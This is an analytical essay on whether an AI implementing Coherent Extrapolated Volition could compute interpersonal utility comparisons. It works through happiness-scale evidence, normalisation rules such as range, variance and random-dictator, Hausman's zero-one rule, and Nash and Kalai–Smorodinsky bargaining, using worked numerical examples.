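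*Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* found that participants could learn other people's preferences by watching their choices, and then put those preferences on a common scale to decide what was best for the group. People therefore have a way of making such comparisons, but the experiment can't show that their scale is right, since Kai and Lotte would have looked exactly alike to anyone who had only watched them choose.

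### Facts that knowledge could find

Extrapolation does not seem to make interpersonal utility comparison computable. Better knowledge can reveal how strongly people feel only if there are facts about this to find, and an AI that knows those facts can use them without first idealising anyone's wishes.

A defender of CEV could reply that extrapolated people would know whatever the AI knew, including how strongly everyone feels.

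But the dynamic adds up the numbers, so it needs the unit. Ana's knowledge affects the result only if it changes what she wants. If she learns that Ben's step is worth two of hers, she might decide to let him have Y or still want X. A perfect reading of everyone's feelings would give the AI a unit of feeling even if it left their wishes as they are today. Making everyone wiser and kinder would not give it one without that reading. The reply therefore does not resolve the first half of the dilemma, although a defender may fairly say that CEV always assumed a very knowledgeable AI.

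Extrapolation could still help decide how to use the facts. A perfect reading might show that Kai feels ten times as much as Lotte, but not that his wishes should count ten times as much whenever the two conflict. Some people would accept that weighting because they think a wish matters as much as it matters to the person who has it. Others would object that Lotte's life is the only one she has and that she should not lose nearly every dispute for being calm. Someone has to make this value judgement before the AI can use the reading to choose between outcomes. Extrapolated people might agree on it after hearing more arguments, but they would be agreeing on how to use a measurement that the AI had made without their help.

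The second half of the dilemma assumes that either all comparisons have a factual answer or none do, though it looks safer than the first half because nobody can discover a fact that doesn't exist. There might be a fact that someone under torture has more at stake than someone who is slightly bored, but no fact about whether Ana's pleasure in X exceeds Ben's in Y. More knowledge would then settle some comparisons but could never settle others.

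### Whether people use happiness scales alike

Surveys already ask millions of people to rate their happiness or satisfaction, often from 0 to 10. If everyone used the scale the same way, their answers would provide a common unit of feeling without any brain readings. *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out four conditions for this. Feelings have to come in amounts, equal steps in the answers have to match equal steps in feeling, and the scale has to mean the same thing over time and to different people. *A Happy Probability* (2024) adds that the scales may not meet this ideal exactly, so the useful question is how close they come.

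*The comparability of subjective scales* tentatively concludes that people's scales are similar enough to compare. It argues that people want to be understood, so they use a scale as they expect everyone else to, with 10 for the happiest anyone can actually be. This probably removes many differences between their scales. But Lotte, who has never felt anything like Kai's delight, could sincerely believe her own best day was a 10.

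People's answers help predict what they do next. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that returned to the same people year after year, over 34 years in Germany, 25 in the United Kingdom and 20 in Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, the satisfaction rating predicted what people did better than a set of economic and social facts, such as income, education and marital status. The difference was sometimes tiny. For separations in Australia, satisfaction accounted for 19.3 per cent of the variation and the other facts for 19.1 per cent (both figures include the effects of age and of lasting differences between people). The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra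 point of satisfaction.

This evidence is less useful for comparing Kai with Lotte than it looks. The main estimates compare each person with their own average. More fundamentally, Kaiser and Oswald check feelings against actions, and actions depend on the drawbacks people feel as well as the benefits. If a bad job makes Lotte a tenth as miserable as Kai, but she also finds job-hunting a tenth as unpleasant, both may answer 3 out of 10 and both may resign. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests testing whether the link between satisfaction and action differs between men and women or between age groups, but identical links would not prove that the groups feel equally strongly.

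In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied scale use directly. They asked 3,358 Americans, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate aspects of their lives by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The same people answered 18 calibration questions, which should have the same correct answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curvy a line is, and nine described a situation to imagine being in. Since everyone sees the same circle, differences in the answers should reflect differences in how people use the slider.

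Leaving out random error, their model of an answer is

r = γ + α + β·(w − γ)

Here r is the person's answer and w is what the average answer would be if everybody were in that person's state. The constant γ is about 60. A person's α moves all their answers up or down, and their β stretches or compresses them. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that α has a standard deviation of 7.87 points and that β is between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95 per cent of people.

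For gains, only β matters, because α cancels when we subtract one of a person's answers from another. Suppose Ana and Ben both report a rise of 8 points. If Ana's β is 1.6 and Ben's is 0.4, her gain on the common scale is 8/1.6 = 5 and his is 8/0.4 = 20. Those β values are the ends of the range, but even people one standard deviation either side of the average, at about 1.3 and 0.7, differ by a factor of nearly two, while the choice between X and Y depended on a factor of 1.11.

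Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction on body height, which people rated on the slider and also gave in feet and inches. The correction raised the agreement between the two from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, and for weight it raised the agreement from 0.40 to 0.91. It also cut the variance in well-being by more than half, though about four fifths of that drop came from removing random error. They advise against correcting individual people's answers, because even 18 questions leave each β too uncertain. This limit is only practical, since an AI could ask thousands of questions or read the answer from the brain.

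A more serious problem is that there is no objective measure of happiness to check people's ratings against. The method assumes that people who exaggerate the darkness of circles exaggerate their happiness to the same degree, but only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to different kinds of question. It also assumes that it is meaningful to say two people are in "the same state". Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling the corrected figure "true" well-being, because that would require further philosophical assumptions. In comments on their paper, Kaiser (2026) asks whether the results hold in other cultures and, more importantly here, whether what people report is the same thing as utility.

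### Feeling something and wanting it

Economists distinguish decision utility, which describes what people choose, from experienced utility, which describes how good or bad they feel. They usually assume the two coincide, but people can want things they will never experience. Ben might want Y because it preserves a forest he does not expect to visit. Despite its remark about neurotransmitters, Arbital opposes serving pepperoni pizza to a vegetarian just because it would taste best to them.

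This makes it hard to use feelings to set the unit for preferences. Suppose a perfect hedometer gives these readings for Ben:

| Outcome | Ben's utility | Ben's feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 10 |
| X | 0.1 | 11 |
| W | 0.4 | 20 |
| Y | 1 | 22 |

Ana's reading is 15 points higher in X than in Y, and her utility is 1 higher. Ben's utility also rises by 1 across his whole range, from Z to Y, but his reading rises by only 12 points. If we match the scales using that range, his multiplier is 12/15, or 0.8, and X wins. If we use his step from Z to W, he gets 10 points for 0.4 of utility, or 25 points per unit. His multiplier is then 25/15, or about 1.67, and Y wins. Both calculations use accurate readings. They would agree if Ben's feelings rose in proportion to his utilities, which would put his reading in W at 14.8, but feelings don't have to rise that way. We could also ignore utilities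 and add up feelings, which favours X by 15 to 11, but then the forest counts for nothing and the AI is no longer acting on what Ben wants.

Extrapolation may also change the feelings that the AI is supposed to measure. Suppose Ana would now feel 15 points better in X than in Y, mostly because of a fear that she would like to lose. Without that fear, she would feel only 6 points better in X, while Ben would still feel 11 points better in Y. The total therefore favours X if the AI uses present feelings and Y if it uses extrapolated ones. The AI could also use the feelings of the person who will live with the result, who may be neither today's Ana nor her extrapolated self.

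Pivato discusses a similar question about therapy and education, which also turn people into somewhat different people. He thinks we should compare the well-being of the earlier and later person directly, rather than let either one's preferences decide. That avoids favouring one of them in advance, but it requires an interpersonal comparison, so the AI cannot get its unit this way. Even with a more precise hedometer, somebody would have to decide whose feelings count.

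### Comparisons that hold only roughly

People seem quite sure of some comparisons and uncertain about others. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) describes Zara, who is safe and healthy along with her family and friends, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Almost anyone would say Zara is better off, but if the two lived in similar circumstances, it could be impossible to say who was. Sen had earlier asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, and thought any reasonable theory should be able to answer.

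Sen proposed allowing a range of multipliers instead of picking one, and ranking one outcome above another only if its total is larger for every choice of multipliers in the range. Pivato suggests one way to set the range. In a simple version of his model, people's scales share a zero point, such as the value of permanent unconsciousness, but differ in their units. If two people are a psychological distance d apart, the ratio between their units lies between c⁻ᵈ and cᵈ, where c is a constant greater than 1.

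To apply this to Ana and Ben's original numbers, let c be 2 and d be 1. Ben's multiplier k can then be anything from 0.5 to 2.

| Ranking | Holds when | For k from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X above Z | always | settled |
| Y above W | always | settled |
| X above W | k is below 3.33 | settled |
| Z above W | k is below 2.5 | settled |
| X above Y | k is below 1.11 | open |
| Z above Y | k is below 1 | open |

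As before, the first two rankings need no comparison between people. The next two need only a rough one. The last two would require more precision than the range allows. The result is a partial ranking, with X above Z, Z above W, and Y above W but unranked against X and Z.

If Ana and Ben were more alike, at a distance of 0.1, k would lie between 0.93 and 1.07, and X would rank above Y. The range widens with distance because small errors can compound. Pivato also considers people who can compare themselves accurately only with others much like them, and shows how, under certain conditions, these local comparisons can link up into comparisons between distant minds. If a chain of 100 comparisons connected Ana to Ben and each could be wrong by 1 per cent, the whole chain could be wrong by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

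Unlike knowledge alone, extrapolation might make people's minds more alike, because they would have grown up farther together. If it did, the ranges would narrow and more rankings would be settled. But these comparisons would be between the extrapolated people, and someone would still have to justify the value of c and the measure of distance.

A range can also result when different instruments give different values. Pivato mentions blood levels of endorphin, dopamine and stress hormones as crude hedometers. If one gave a k of 0.5 and another a k of 2, an AI could still act on every comparison that came out the same under both values. He notes that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions. They would probably also be enough for much of the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky expected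 from CEV.

Pivato gives two interpretations of the open cases. The first is that k has an exact value that nobody knows, just as one of two distant events may have come first although observers can't time them precisely enough to tell. A sufficiently knowledgeable AI would then narrow the range of possible values until it was clear whether X or Y was better. The second is that k has no exact value. In relativity, some pairs of distant events have no order in time that all observers share, however good their clocks are, and it may be similarly meaningless to ask whether Ben's gain is larger than Ana's loss. If W will happen unless the AI acts, the AI has good reason under either interpretation to replace it with X or Y, but under the second, no fact about how Ana and Ben feel would determine which to choose.

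## Rescaling extrapolated preferences to a common range or spread

If no fact about feeling settles the choice between X and Y, an AI could still choose by normalising people's utility functions, which requires only the functions and a list of outcomes. Stuart Armstrong used a normalisation to build an explicit model of CEV in his LessWrong post *CEV-inspired models*. He complained that without such models, people's predictions about CEV mostly reveal whether they like the idea, and argued that even a bad model would give them something to improve.

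### Armstrong's model

The model has three steps. First, the AI works out what a person would choose in many hypothetical situations. Some of these choices will be inconsistent with each other, so the AI then consults the person's higher-order preferences, meaning their views about what their preferences should be. For example, it would tell the person with circular pizza preferences about the circle and ask how to break it. For people who have never thought about consistency, the AI would derive consistent sets of preferences from their choices and ask them to pick one. Armstrong tells his readers to "wave your hands wildly" at the remaining difficulties, such as people who refuse to choose, and assumes that everybody ends up with a utility function.

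In the third step, the AI rescales each function so that 1 is the expected utility the person would get if the AI did exactly what they wanted, and 0 is what they would get if it worked completely against them. It then adds the rescaled functions. Relative utilitarianism uses the same scaling, and here the endpoints depend on what the AI can do.

The second step is a limited kind of extrapolation, since it makes people consistent but not wiser. One commenter suggested simulating each person until they reached reflective equilibrium, where further thought wouldn't change their views, and then asking what they wanted. The reply was that this is possible but harder to define and model. Even with a better second step, the third step would still have to supply the common unit.

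### Six rules for Ana and Ben

Armstrong's third step is one of a family of rules. Write max, min and mean for the highest, lowest and average utility that a person gives to the outcomes on a list, and σ for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Three of the rules are

range: u′ = (u − min) / (max − min)

variance: u′ = (u − mean) / σ

max-mean: u′ = (u − mean) / (max − mean)

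Only the divisor affects which outcome wins, since subtracting the min or the mean just moves the zero point.

Range normalisation leaves Ana's and Ben's original utilities unchanged because both already run from 0 to 1, so X wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Variance normalisation divides each person's four utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ana and about 0.3897 for Ben, whose utilities are closer together. X then totals 1/0.5 + 0.1/0.3897, or about 2.26, and Y totals 1/0.3897, or about 2.57, so Y wins. Ben's multiplier is 1.28 times Ana's, which is above the 1.11 at which Y overtakes X.

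Suppose Y is a new park, and its benches could be green, white or blue. Ana and Ben don't care about the colour, but listing each colour separately gives six outcomes, three of which are versions of Y. Ana's σ falls to about 0.4714 and Ben's rises to about 0.4337. X now totals about 2.35 and Y about 2.31, so X wins again.

The table adds three more rules. Ben's multiplier is relative to Ana's.

| What the rule makes equal | Ben's multiplier, four outcomes | Winner | Ben's multiplier, Y listed three times | Winner |
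|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (max − min) | 1.00 | X | 1.00 | X |
| Variance | 1.28 | Y | 1.09 | X |
| Average distance from the median | 1.54 | Y | 0.80 | X |
| Average distance between two outcomes | 1.21 | Y | 0.96 | X |
| Max − mean | 0.80 | X | 1.60 | Y |
| Mean − min | 1.33 | Y | 0.57 | X |

All six rules pass the doubling test, so their results don't depend on an arbitrary unit. But five of them give a different winner once the list of outcomes includes the colour of the benches. The results of those five depend on how somebody divided the possibilities into outcomes, and however much we knew about Ana and Ben, we couldn't tell from it whether Y is one outcome or three.

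### Equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord worked on these rules with Armstrong and came to favour variance. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and has to compare the stakes under each, but they think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. They judge each rule by a principle of equal say, which holds that two theories should have equal influence on what a person does if that person has equal confidence in them. For CEV, the principle would give equal influence to people who count equally. It would rule out results like Hana's, whose multiplier was 500 times Gil's because the planner chose avoiding paperclips as the unit.

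Their case against range normalisation concerns preferences with different shapes. Suppose Vera and Will each rank 100 outcomes. Vera puts 50 at the top of her scale and 50 at the bottom. Will puts one at the top, one at the bottom and the other 98 close together in the middle. If both scales run from 0 to 1, two outcomes differ by a full unit for Vera in about half of all pairwise choices, while for Will the difference is almost always tiny. Variance normalisation multiplies Will's utilities by a factor about seven times as large as Vera's.

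The paper gives the example of Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism with limits, where nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, lying is as bad according to the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is according to the first. She would therefore have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001 per cent. Ana, like the theory that forbids lying, puts every outcome at the top or the bottom of her scale, so variance normalisation gives her less weight than Ben on the list of four outcomes.

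Max-mean fails for a different reason. Suppose one person finds 99 outcomes equally good and one terrible, and another has exactly the opposite preferences. On scales from 0 to 1, the gap between max and mean is 0.01 for the first person and 0.99 for the second, so the first person's multiplier is 99 times as large. Mean-min has the opposite bias. Sen mentioned an equivalent rule to show that range was only one of several rules with a claim to be fair. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that equal say gives a reason to choose between these rules.

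### Two definitions of influence

To go beyond examples, they define influence precisely, in two ways. The first starts from a person who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no effect on the sum. Everyone else's say is the distance from their utilities to the nearest set of equal numbers. For Ben, whose utilities for X, Y, Z and W are (0.1, 1, 0, 0.4), the nearest such set is 0.375 four times over. The straight-line distance is

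√(0.275² + 0.625² + 0.375² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.78

The same calculation for Ana gives exactly 1. This distance is always σ times the square root of the number of outcomes, so giving everyone the same distance is equivalent to giving everyone the same variance.

Other ways of measuring distance give different rules. If we add up the four gaps without squaring them, we get the rule based on distance from the median. If we count only the largest gap, we get range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, though it has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike.

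The second definition comes from the study of voting. A theory's power is the chance that a tiny increase in its weight would change the decision, when we know nothing about how the rest of the weight is divided. Giving every theory the same chance leads to the rule based on the average distance between two outcomes. But changing a decision is worth more when more is at stake. If we multiply the chance by how much better the new decision is, measured on the scale the rule itself sets, variance is the only rule that gives every theory equal power. The paper tentatively recommends variance because it follows from what the paper considers the most natural version of each argument.

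These results rule out some options. But two designers who both want Ana and Ben to have equal say, and who know everything about them, could still disagree about whether to use straight-line distance or the largest gap. On the list of four outcomes, the designer using straight-line distance would choose Y, and the one using the largest gap would choose X.

### Weighting the outcomes

An average also needs a measure over options, which determines how much each outcome counts. This could solve the problem with the benches by letting the three colours share the weight that Y had before. But somebody still has to supply the weights, and their choice can change the result. Variance normalisation picks Y if X, Y, Z and W each have a quarter of the weight, but it picks X if Y has half and the other three have a sixth each.

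Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign to options before seeing any evidence. They don't use current beliefs because those change as the person learns and makes decisions, and each change would alter how the theories compare. Different people may have different priors, which is one obstacle to comparing preferences between people this way. They reply that adding up people's preferences already requires a single set of probabilities for everyone. In a CEV, the natural candidate is the AI's own prior. That would make the weights definite, but they would come from the AI's design rather than from anything about Ana and Ben.

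They also recommend rescaling once, across all the decisions one might face, instead of separately for each. Separate rescaling can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. It also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even when it is plainly a small matter for some. Rescaling once is hard in practice, because we have to know roughly where an outcome lies among all possible outcomes. They accept this difficulty because they want to know which choice is correct and leave practical methods for later. The difficulty would not count against computability in the present sense either.

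### What a rescaled number claims

A person who rescales Ana's and Ben's utilities to the same range might mean any of three things, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord carefully distinguish:

- The distance from worst to best really is the same for both of them.
- One of them may really have more at stake, but it is fairer to treat them as equal, perhaps to stop a utility monster from controlling every decision.
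- There is no fact about who has more at stake, but a common scale lets people reach an equitable agreement, as in elections where voters score every candidate between the same two limits.

They take no position on which is right, and disagree with each other about whether equal say has any bearing on the first.

Kai and Lotte are a problem for the first reading. They have the same utility function, so every rule in the table gives them the same multiplier, although Kai feels everything ten times as strongly. *Two platitudes about interpersonal comparisons* (Rossi, 2006) makes the same point about scales that run from 0 to 1. On the second and third readings, treating Kai and Lotte alike is a policy, possibly a good one, but it is a value judgement of the kind that a computable comparison was supposed to avoid.

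In his 1995 article *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the first reading for range normalisation, on the condition that a person's well-being consists in how far the world matches their preferences, whatever they feel about it. Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own ranking. Neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other in preference satisfaction. Anyone who thinks Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of something else, such as misery. The same reasoning makes them equal at the top, and their preferences between gambles determine the levels in between. Hausman calls the result the zero-one rule. Earlier defenders had presented the rule as a matter of fairness, but his argument doesn't rely on fairness.

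Hausman found the zero-one rule's comparisons implausible and took that as a strong reason to deny that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives an example in which two people both have what they would choose above everything else, but one is happy and the other is depressed. Under the rule, they are equally well off. A defender could reply that nobody's best choice could leave them depressed, but that is a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and the rule was supposed to make knowledge of feelings unnecessary.

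Hausman argued that informed and rational preferences, which would include those CEV produces, face the same difficulty. Weintraub (1996), in a critical note on *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She added that if a theory of well-being must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, as he required, other plausible theories face problems too.

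Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply to Hausman in a footnote that their other rules show the zero-one rule is not the only way to compare. This reply seems too quick. Under variance normalisation on the list of four outcomes, Ana's scale has a length of 2 and Ben's 2.57, so taking Ben from complete frustration to complete satisfaction counts for more than doing the same for Ana. Hausman could ask what Ben gets more of. If the rule is only meant to give them equal say, that question doesn't need an answer, but then the rule also doesn't measure how well satisfied either of them is.

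Even if Hausman is right, his rule differs slightly from the one in Armstrong's model, because his scale covers everything a person has conceived of, whereas Armstrong's covers what the AI could bring about. Hausman accepted the awkward consequence that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because they are further below the top of their own scales. Extrapolation would presumably make everyone better at imagining, which would stretch people's scales by different amounts. If a person's utilities have no upper limit, the rule cannot compare them with anyone else's, because the scale has no top.

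The zero-one rule would raise a further problem if CEV included other species. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objected that the rule would assign the same value to moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best as to doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but agreed that the rule probably does give animals and humans equal weight.

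### Whips, stars and other things nobody chooses

Readers of *CEV-inspired models* soon found cases in which an outcome that nobody wants affects who gets what. Suppose Alice and Bob both value a cookie at 1 and no cookie at 0, but Bob also values being whipped at −9. Bob's values span ten units and Alice's span one, so after rescaling to a common range, a cookie counts for 1 if Alice gets it and only 0.1 if Bob does. Alice therefore gets the last cookie because Bob hates being whipped, even though nobody will be whipped. One participant noted that unused possibilities can properly affect what we ought to do, so the example does not prove there is a mistake. Another still thought it looked like a problem here.

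The proposed solution was to rescale over the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes that can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another. Whipping Bob helps no one, so that outcome is not on the boundary, and Bob and Alice get scales of equal length.

Preferences about things that nobody can change cause similar trouble. Rosa and Sven have identical preferences except that Rosa badly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. While nobody can change the number, they would behave identically in every situation they might face. But if this wish takes up nine tenths of Rosa's scale, range normalisation gives her everyday interests a tenth of the weight of Sven's. Armstrong's version avoids this at first, because it considers only what the AI could do. Once the AI can remove a star, Rosa's scale becomes ten times as long. Restricting the list to the Pareto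 boundary would help again if removing a star made nobody worse off. Sven doesn't mind either way, so every outcome on the boundary would have an odd number of stars.

In a large population, though, the restriction might not exclude much, because almost any outcome probably has someone who wants it. A single sadist who wants Bob whipped would put whippings back on the boundary, since leaving Bob alone would be worse for the sadist. A single person who wanted an even number of stars would do the same for Rosa's wish.

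With only Ana and Ben, it excludes so much that the rule no longer picks a winner. X is better than Z for Ben and no worse for Ana, and Y is better than W in the same way, so only X and Y remain on the boundary. After rescaling, each person values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, so X and Y tie. X had won under range normalisation only because the list included Z, which the AI would never have had a reason to choose. Without Z, Ben's utilities run from 0.1 to 1 and his multiplier is 1/0.9 (about 1.11), exactly the value at which Y ties with X.

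### Power, and changing oneself to win

Armstrong's scale also depends on how much the AI can do. Suppose Tara wants as many happy beings in the universe as possible and values each new one equally, while Uri mainly wants a comfortable life. We could rescale each person's utilities to run from the worst to the best outcome they could achieve with one eight-billionth of all resources. If we instead use the worst and best outcomes that an AI in control of everything could achieve, Tara's range becomes eight billion times as wide, while Uri's perhaps only doubles. Any fixed gain for Tara then counts for one four-billionth as much as before, relative to Uri's gains.

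It seems strange for people's relative weights to change because a machine has gained new powers. A defender could reply that the rule measures how much a person cares whether the AI works for or against them, and that this does increase when the AI can do more. But the rule gives a definite answer only after someone decides whose powers to count and at what time. For example, a matter that will be settled tomorrow affects the length of a person's scale today but not next week.

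People whose wishes have no upper limit are the extreme case. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined someone who values every paperclip equally. In a very big universe, turning everything into paperclips would have a value of 1, and a single paperclip would have a value of almost 0. A respondent accepted this and added that part of the universe would then probably become paperclips.

Another objection was that people who expect the AI to rescale their preferences have a reason to change them first. In Cleo and Dan's town, the certain grant beat the coin toss by 1.1 to 1.0, although Dan preferred the toss because he valued a partial grant of 50 million at only 0.2. If he came to value it at 0.05, the toss would win by 1.0 to 0.95. In general, it helps people to care less about differences that are unlikely to matter, because rescaling then enlarges the others.

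Dan could not fool an AI that could read his brain by lying, but he might actually change his preferences before the reading. Commenters discussed having the AI ignore preferences that people had adopted to influence the decision, which would require looking at where everyone's preferences came from. One of them asked how far back to go, and whether his children should benefit if he genetically manipulated their preferences in the womb.

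According to Armstrong, every rule that always picks an outcome on the Pareto boundary gives people such incentives, unless it makes somebody a dictator. Holding a lottery to pick one person and doing what they want gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can be wasteful. If there were a compromise that Ana and Ben both valued at 0.9, an even lottery between X and Y would give Ana only 0.5 on average and Ben 0.55. The discussion also produced a way to get some of the benefits of both approaches. The AI could work out what people's preferences would have been if they had expected such a lottery, and then use those preferences to find an outcome on the boundary.

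### Armstrong's later assessment

Armstrong later wrote of his work with the other three in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they had not found a rule that was clearly better than the others in every way. He was surprised by how well range normalisation did. He called it the dumbest of the rules, but it had every desirable formal property he thought any of them could have. In particular, it was the only one unaffected by adding copies of existing options, like the park with different benches.

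He was also worried that variance normalisation is sensitive to facts that nobody cares about. Suppose the AI will decide a matter that concerns only Ben, who values one decision at 1 and the other at 0. There are two possible policies, and the σ of their values is 0.5. Now suppose the AI will first learn whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, with equal chances. It could decide differently in each case, so there are now four policies, worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to Ben on average, and σ falls to about 0.354. His multiplier therefore rises by about 41 per cent, even though he doesn't care about the star. If the AI had already settled everything that Ana cares about before it saw the star, her multiplier would not change. Range normalisation avoids this problem because Ben's best and worst policies are still worth 1 and 0.

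Armstrong nevertheless found it hard to say why the worst case should matter, and suspected that it would make the rule open to extortion. He preferred the interpretation of max-mean, which compares a person's best policy with a random one. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disliked range normalisation for a similar reason, because extremely remote possibilities would determine the weights. In the comments he suggested making one dollar equally valuable under every theory, but then found a flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns, an extra dollar is worth more under that theory when we spend less on it. Equalising the value of that dollar across theories lowers the theory's weight, so we spend even less on it, until it gets nothing.

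A random policy has the same problem as a list of outcomes, because it depends on how we count the options. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaced it with a random dictator policy, which picks one person at random and does what is best for them. Write best(u) for the expected utility of a person's favourite policy and rd(u) for what they would expect from the random dictator. The rule is then

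u′ = u / (best(u) − rd(u))

Adding copies of an option makes no difference, and the comparison involves only options that someone would choose. The lottery only sets the scale, so the AI can still choose a compromise. Suppose n people all have different favourites but share a second choice, which each values at 0.5, with everything else at 0. The second choice wins whenever n is greater than 2.

The result depends on what Ana would pick as dictator, since she is indifferent between X and Z. If she would pick X, the lottery gives her 0.5 and Ben 0.55. The divisors are then 0.5 and 0.45, and X and Y both total 2.22. With two people, their favourites always tie under this rule. If Ana would pick Z, the lottery gives Ben 0.5, his divisor rises to 0.5, and X wins by 2.2 to 2.0. Ana therefore does better by being willing to pick the outcome that is worse for Ben. One commenter foresaw this kind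 of tactic and suggested that people might even give up a little of their own utility to weaken others.

The rule also gives majorities extra weight. Suppose nine people want one outcome, a tenth wants another, and each values their own favourite at 1 and the alternative at 0. The nine each expect 0.9 from the lottery, so the rule divides their utilities by 0.1, which multiplies them by 10. The tenth expects 0.1, so the rule divides that person's utilities by 0.9, which multiplies them by about 1.11. The majority therefore wins by 90 to 1.11, or 81 to 1, instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong noticed this double counting but was unsure how serious it was, and the simple corrections he considered also had problems.

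Another writer on the forum, Wei Dai, asked what happens when the AI learns something after it has rescaled. Suppose it sets Tara's multiplier while unsure how large the universe is. If the universe turns out larger than expected, almost all of the AI's effort goes to satisfying her preferences, and if smaller, almost none does. Armstrong suggested rescaling separately for each possible size. He noted that this would give views like Tara's less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and he kept looking for a better method.

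### What is left to compute

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) compares the problem to translation. Evidence about how people speak may fit several incompatible dictionaries, but translators manage because long-standing conventions select one. List argues that utility comparisons are possible in the same way if we add a normative assumption about certain states of affairs, or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable. "Everyone's best outcome is worth the same" could be such an assumption. It would be less arbitrary than multiplying Ben's numbers by 2, because people can give reasons for it and apply it to everybody, but knowing more about Ana and Ben would not establish it.

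Anyone can calculate the multipliers from the extrapolated utilities once a designer has specified a rule, the outcomes it covers and, if the rule uses an average, the weights. Oesterheld (2018) writes in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* that his attempt to define everyone's welfare in a simple simulated world makes the problem of comparison more explicit but doesn't solve it. Extrapolation could improve the utilities used in the calculation, but Ana's and Ben's were already as good as extrapolation could make them. The designer still has to choose the rule and the list of outcomes to get from their utilities to X or Y.

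## Bargaining instead of comparing

Two strangers can agree on a price for a bicycle without knowing whether the buyer would enjoy cycling more than the seller would enjoy the money. Each only needs to know whether they prefer the deal to no deal. Extrapolated people might settle their remaining conflicts the same way, without anyone having to put their utilities on a common scale, and the AI would carry out whatever they would agree to.

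### A deal between Ana and Ben

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes that people could agree on and a disagreement point, which is the outcome they get if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben, the product is

(u(Ana) − d(Ana)) · (u(Ben) − d(Ben))

where d is a person's utility at the disagreement point, and the only candidates are outcomes that leave neither of them below it.

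Doubling Ben's numbers also doubles his d, so his gain from every outcome doubles, and so does every product. The products stay in the same order, so the solution passes the doubling test. Listing Y three times, once for each colour of bench, doesn't change the solution either.

Only X, Y and lotteries between them are on the Pareto boundary, so Ana and Ben will bargain over these. If X has probability p, Ana's expected utility is p and Ben's is 0.1p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.9p. If each gets their worst value when they fail to agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the product of their gains, p(1 − 0.9p), is largest when p is 5/9. If they get W when they fail to agree, Ben has 0.4 without a deal, so the product becomes p(0.6 − 0.9p) and p falls to 1/3. Ben gets a better deal because he has less to lose if the talks fail.

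For any disagreement point (a, b), the Nash solution gives X a probability of

p = (1 − b + 0.9a) / 1.8

or the nearest probability that both would accept. Ana's chance of getting X rises with her own fallback and falls with Ben's.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975, in which everyone gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. From (0, 0), Ana and Ben could each have gained up to 1, so p has to equal 1 − 0.9p, which makes it about 0.53. This solution also passes the doubling test. Nash assumed that removing outcomes other than the agreed one should not change the agreement. Some critics object that the best a person could have hoped for should affect what they settle for. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's assumption with monotonicity, which roughly means that better opportunities for a person should never leave that person with less.

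| If they fail to agree | Ana, Ben | Chance of X (Nash) | Chance of X (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their worst value on the full list | 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Each gets their worst value out of X and Y | 0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They get W | 0, 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A coin decides who chooses, and Ana would choose Z | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| They get Z | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

With bargaining, the designer no longer chooses a unit of utility, but has to choose a starting point and a bargaining solution instead. The designer can't favour Ben by doubling his numbers, but can favour him by starting the talks from W.

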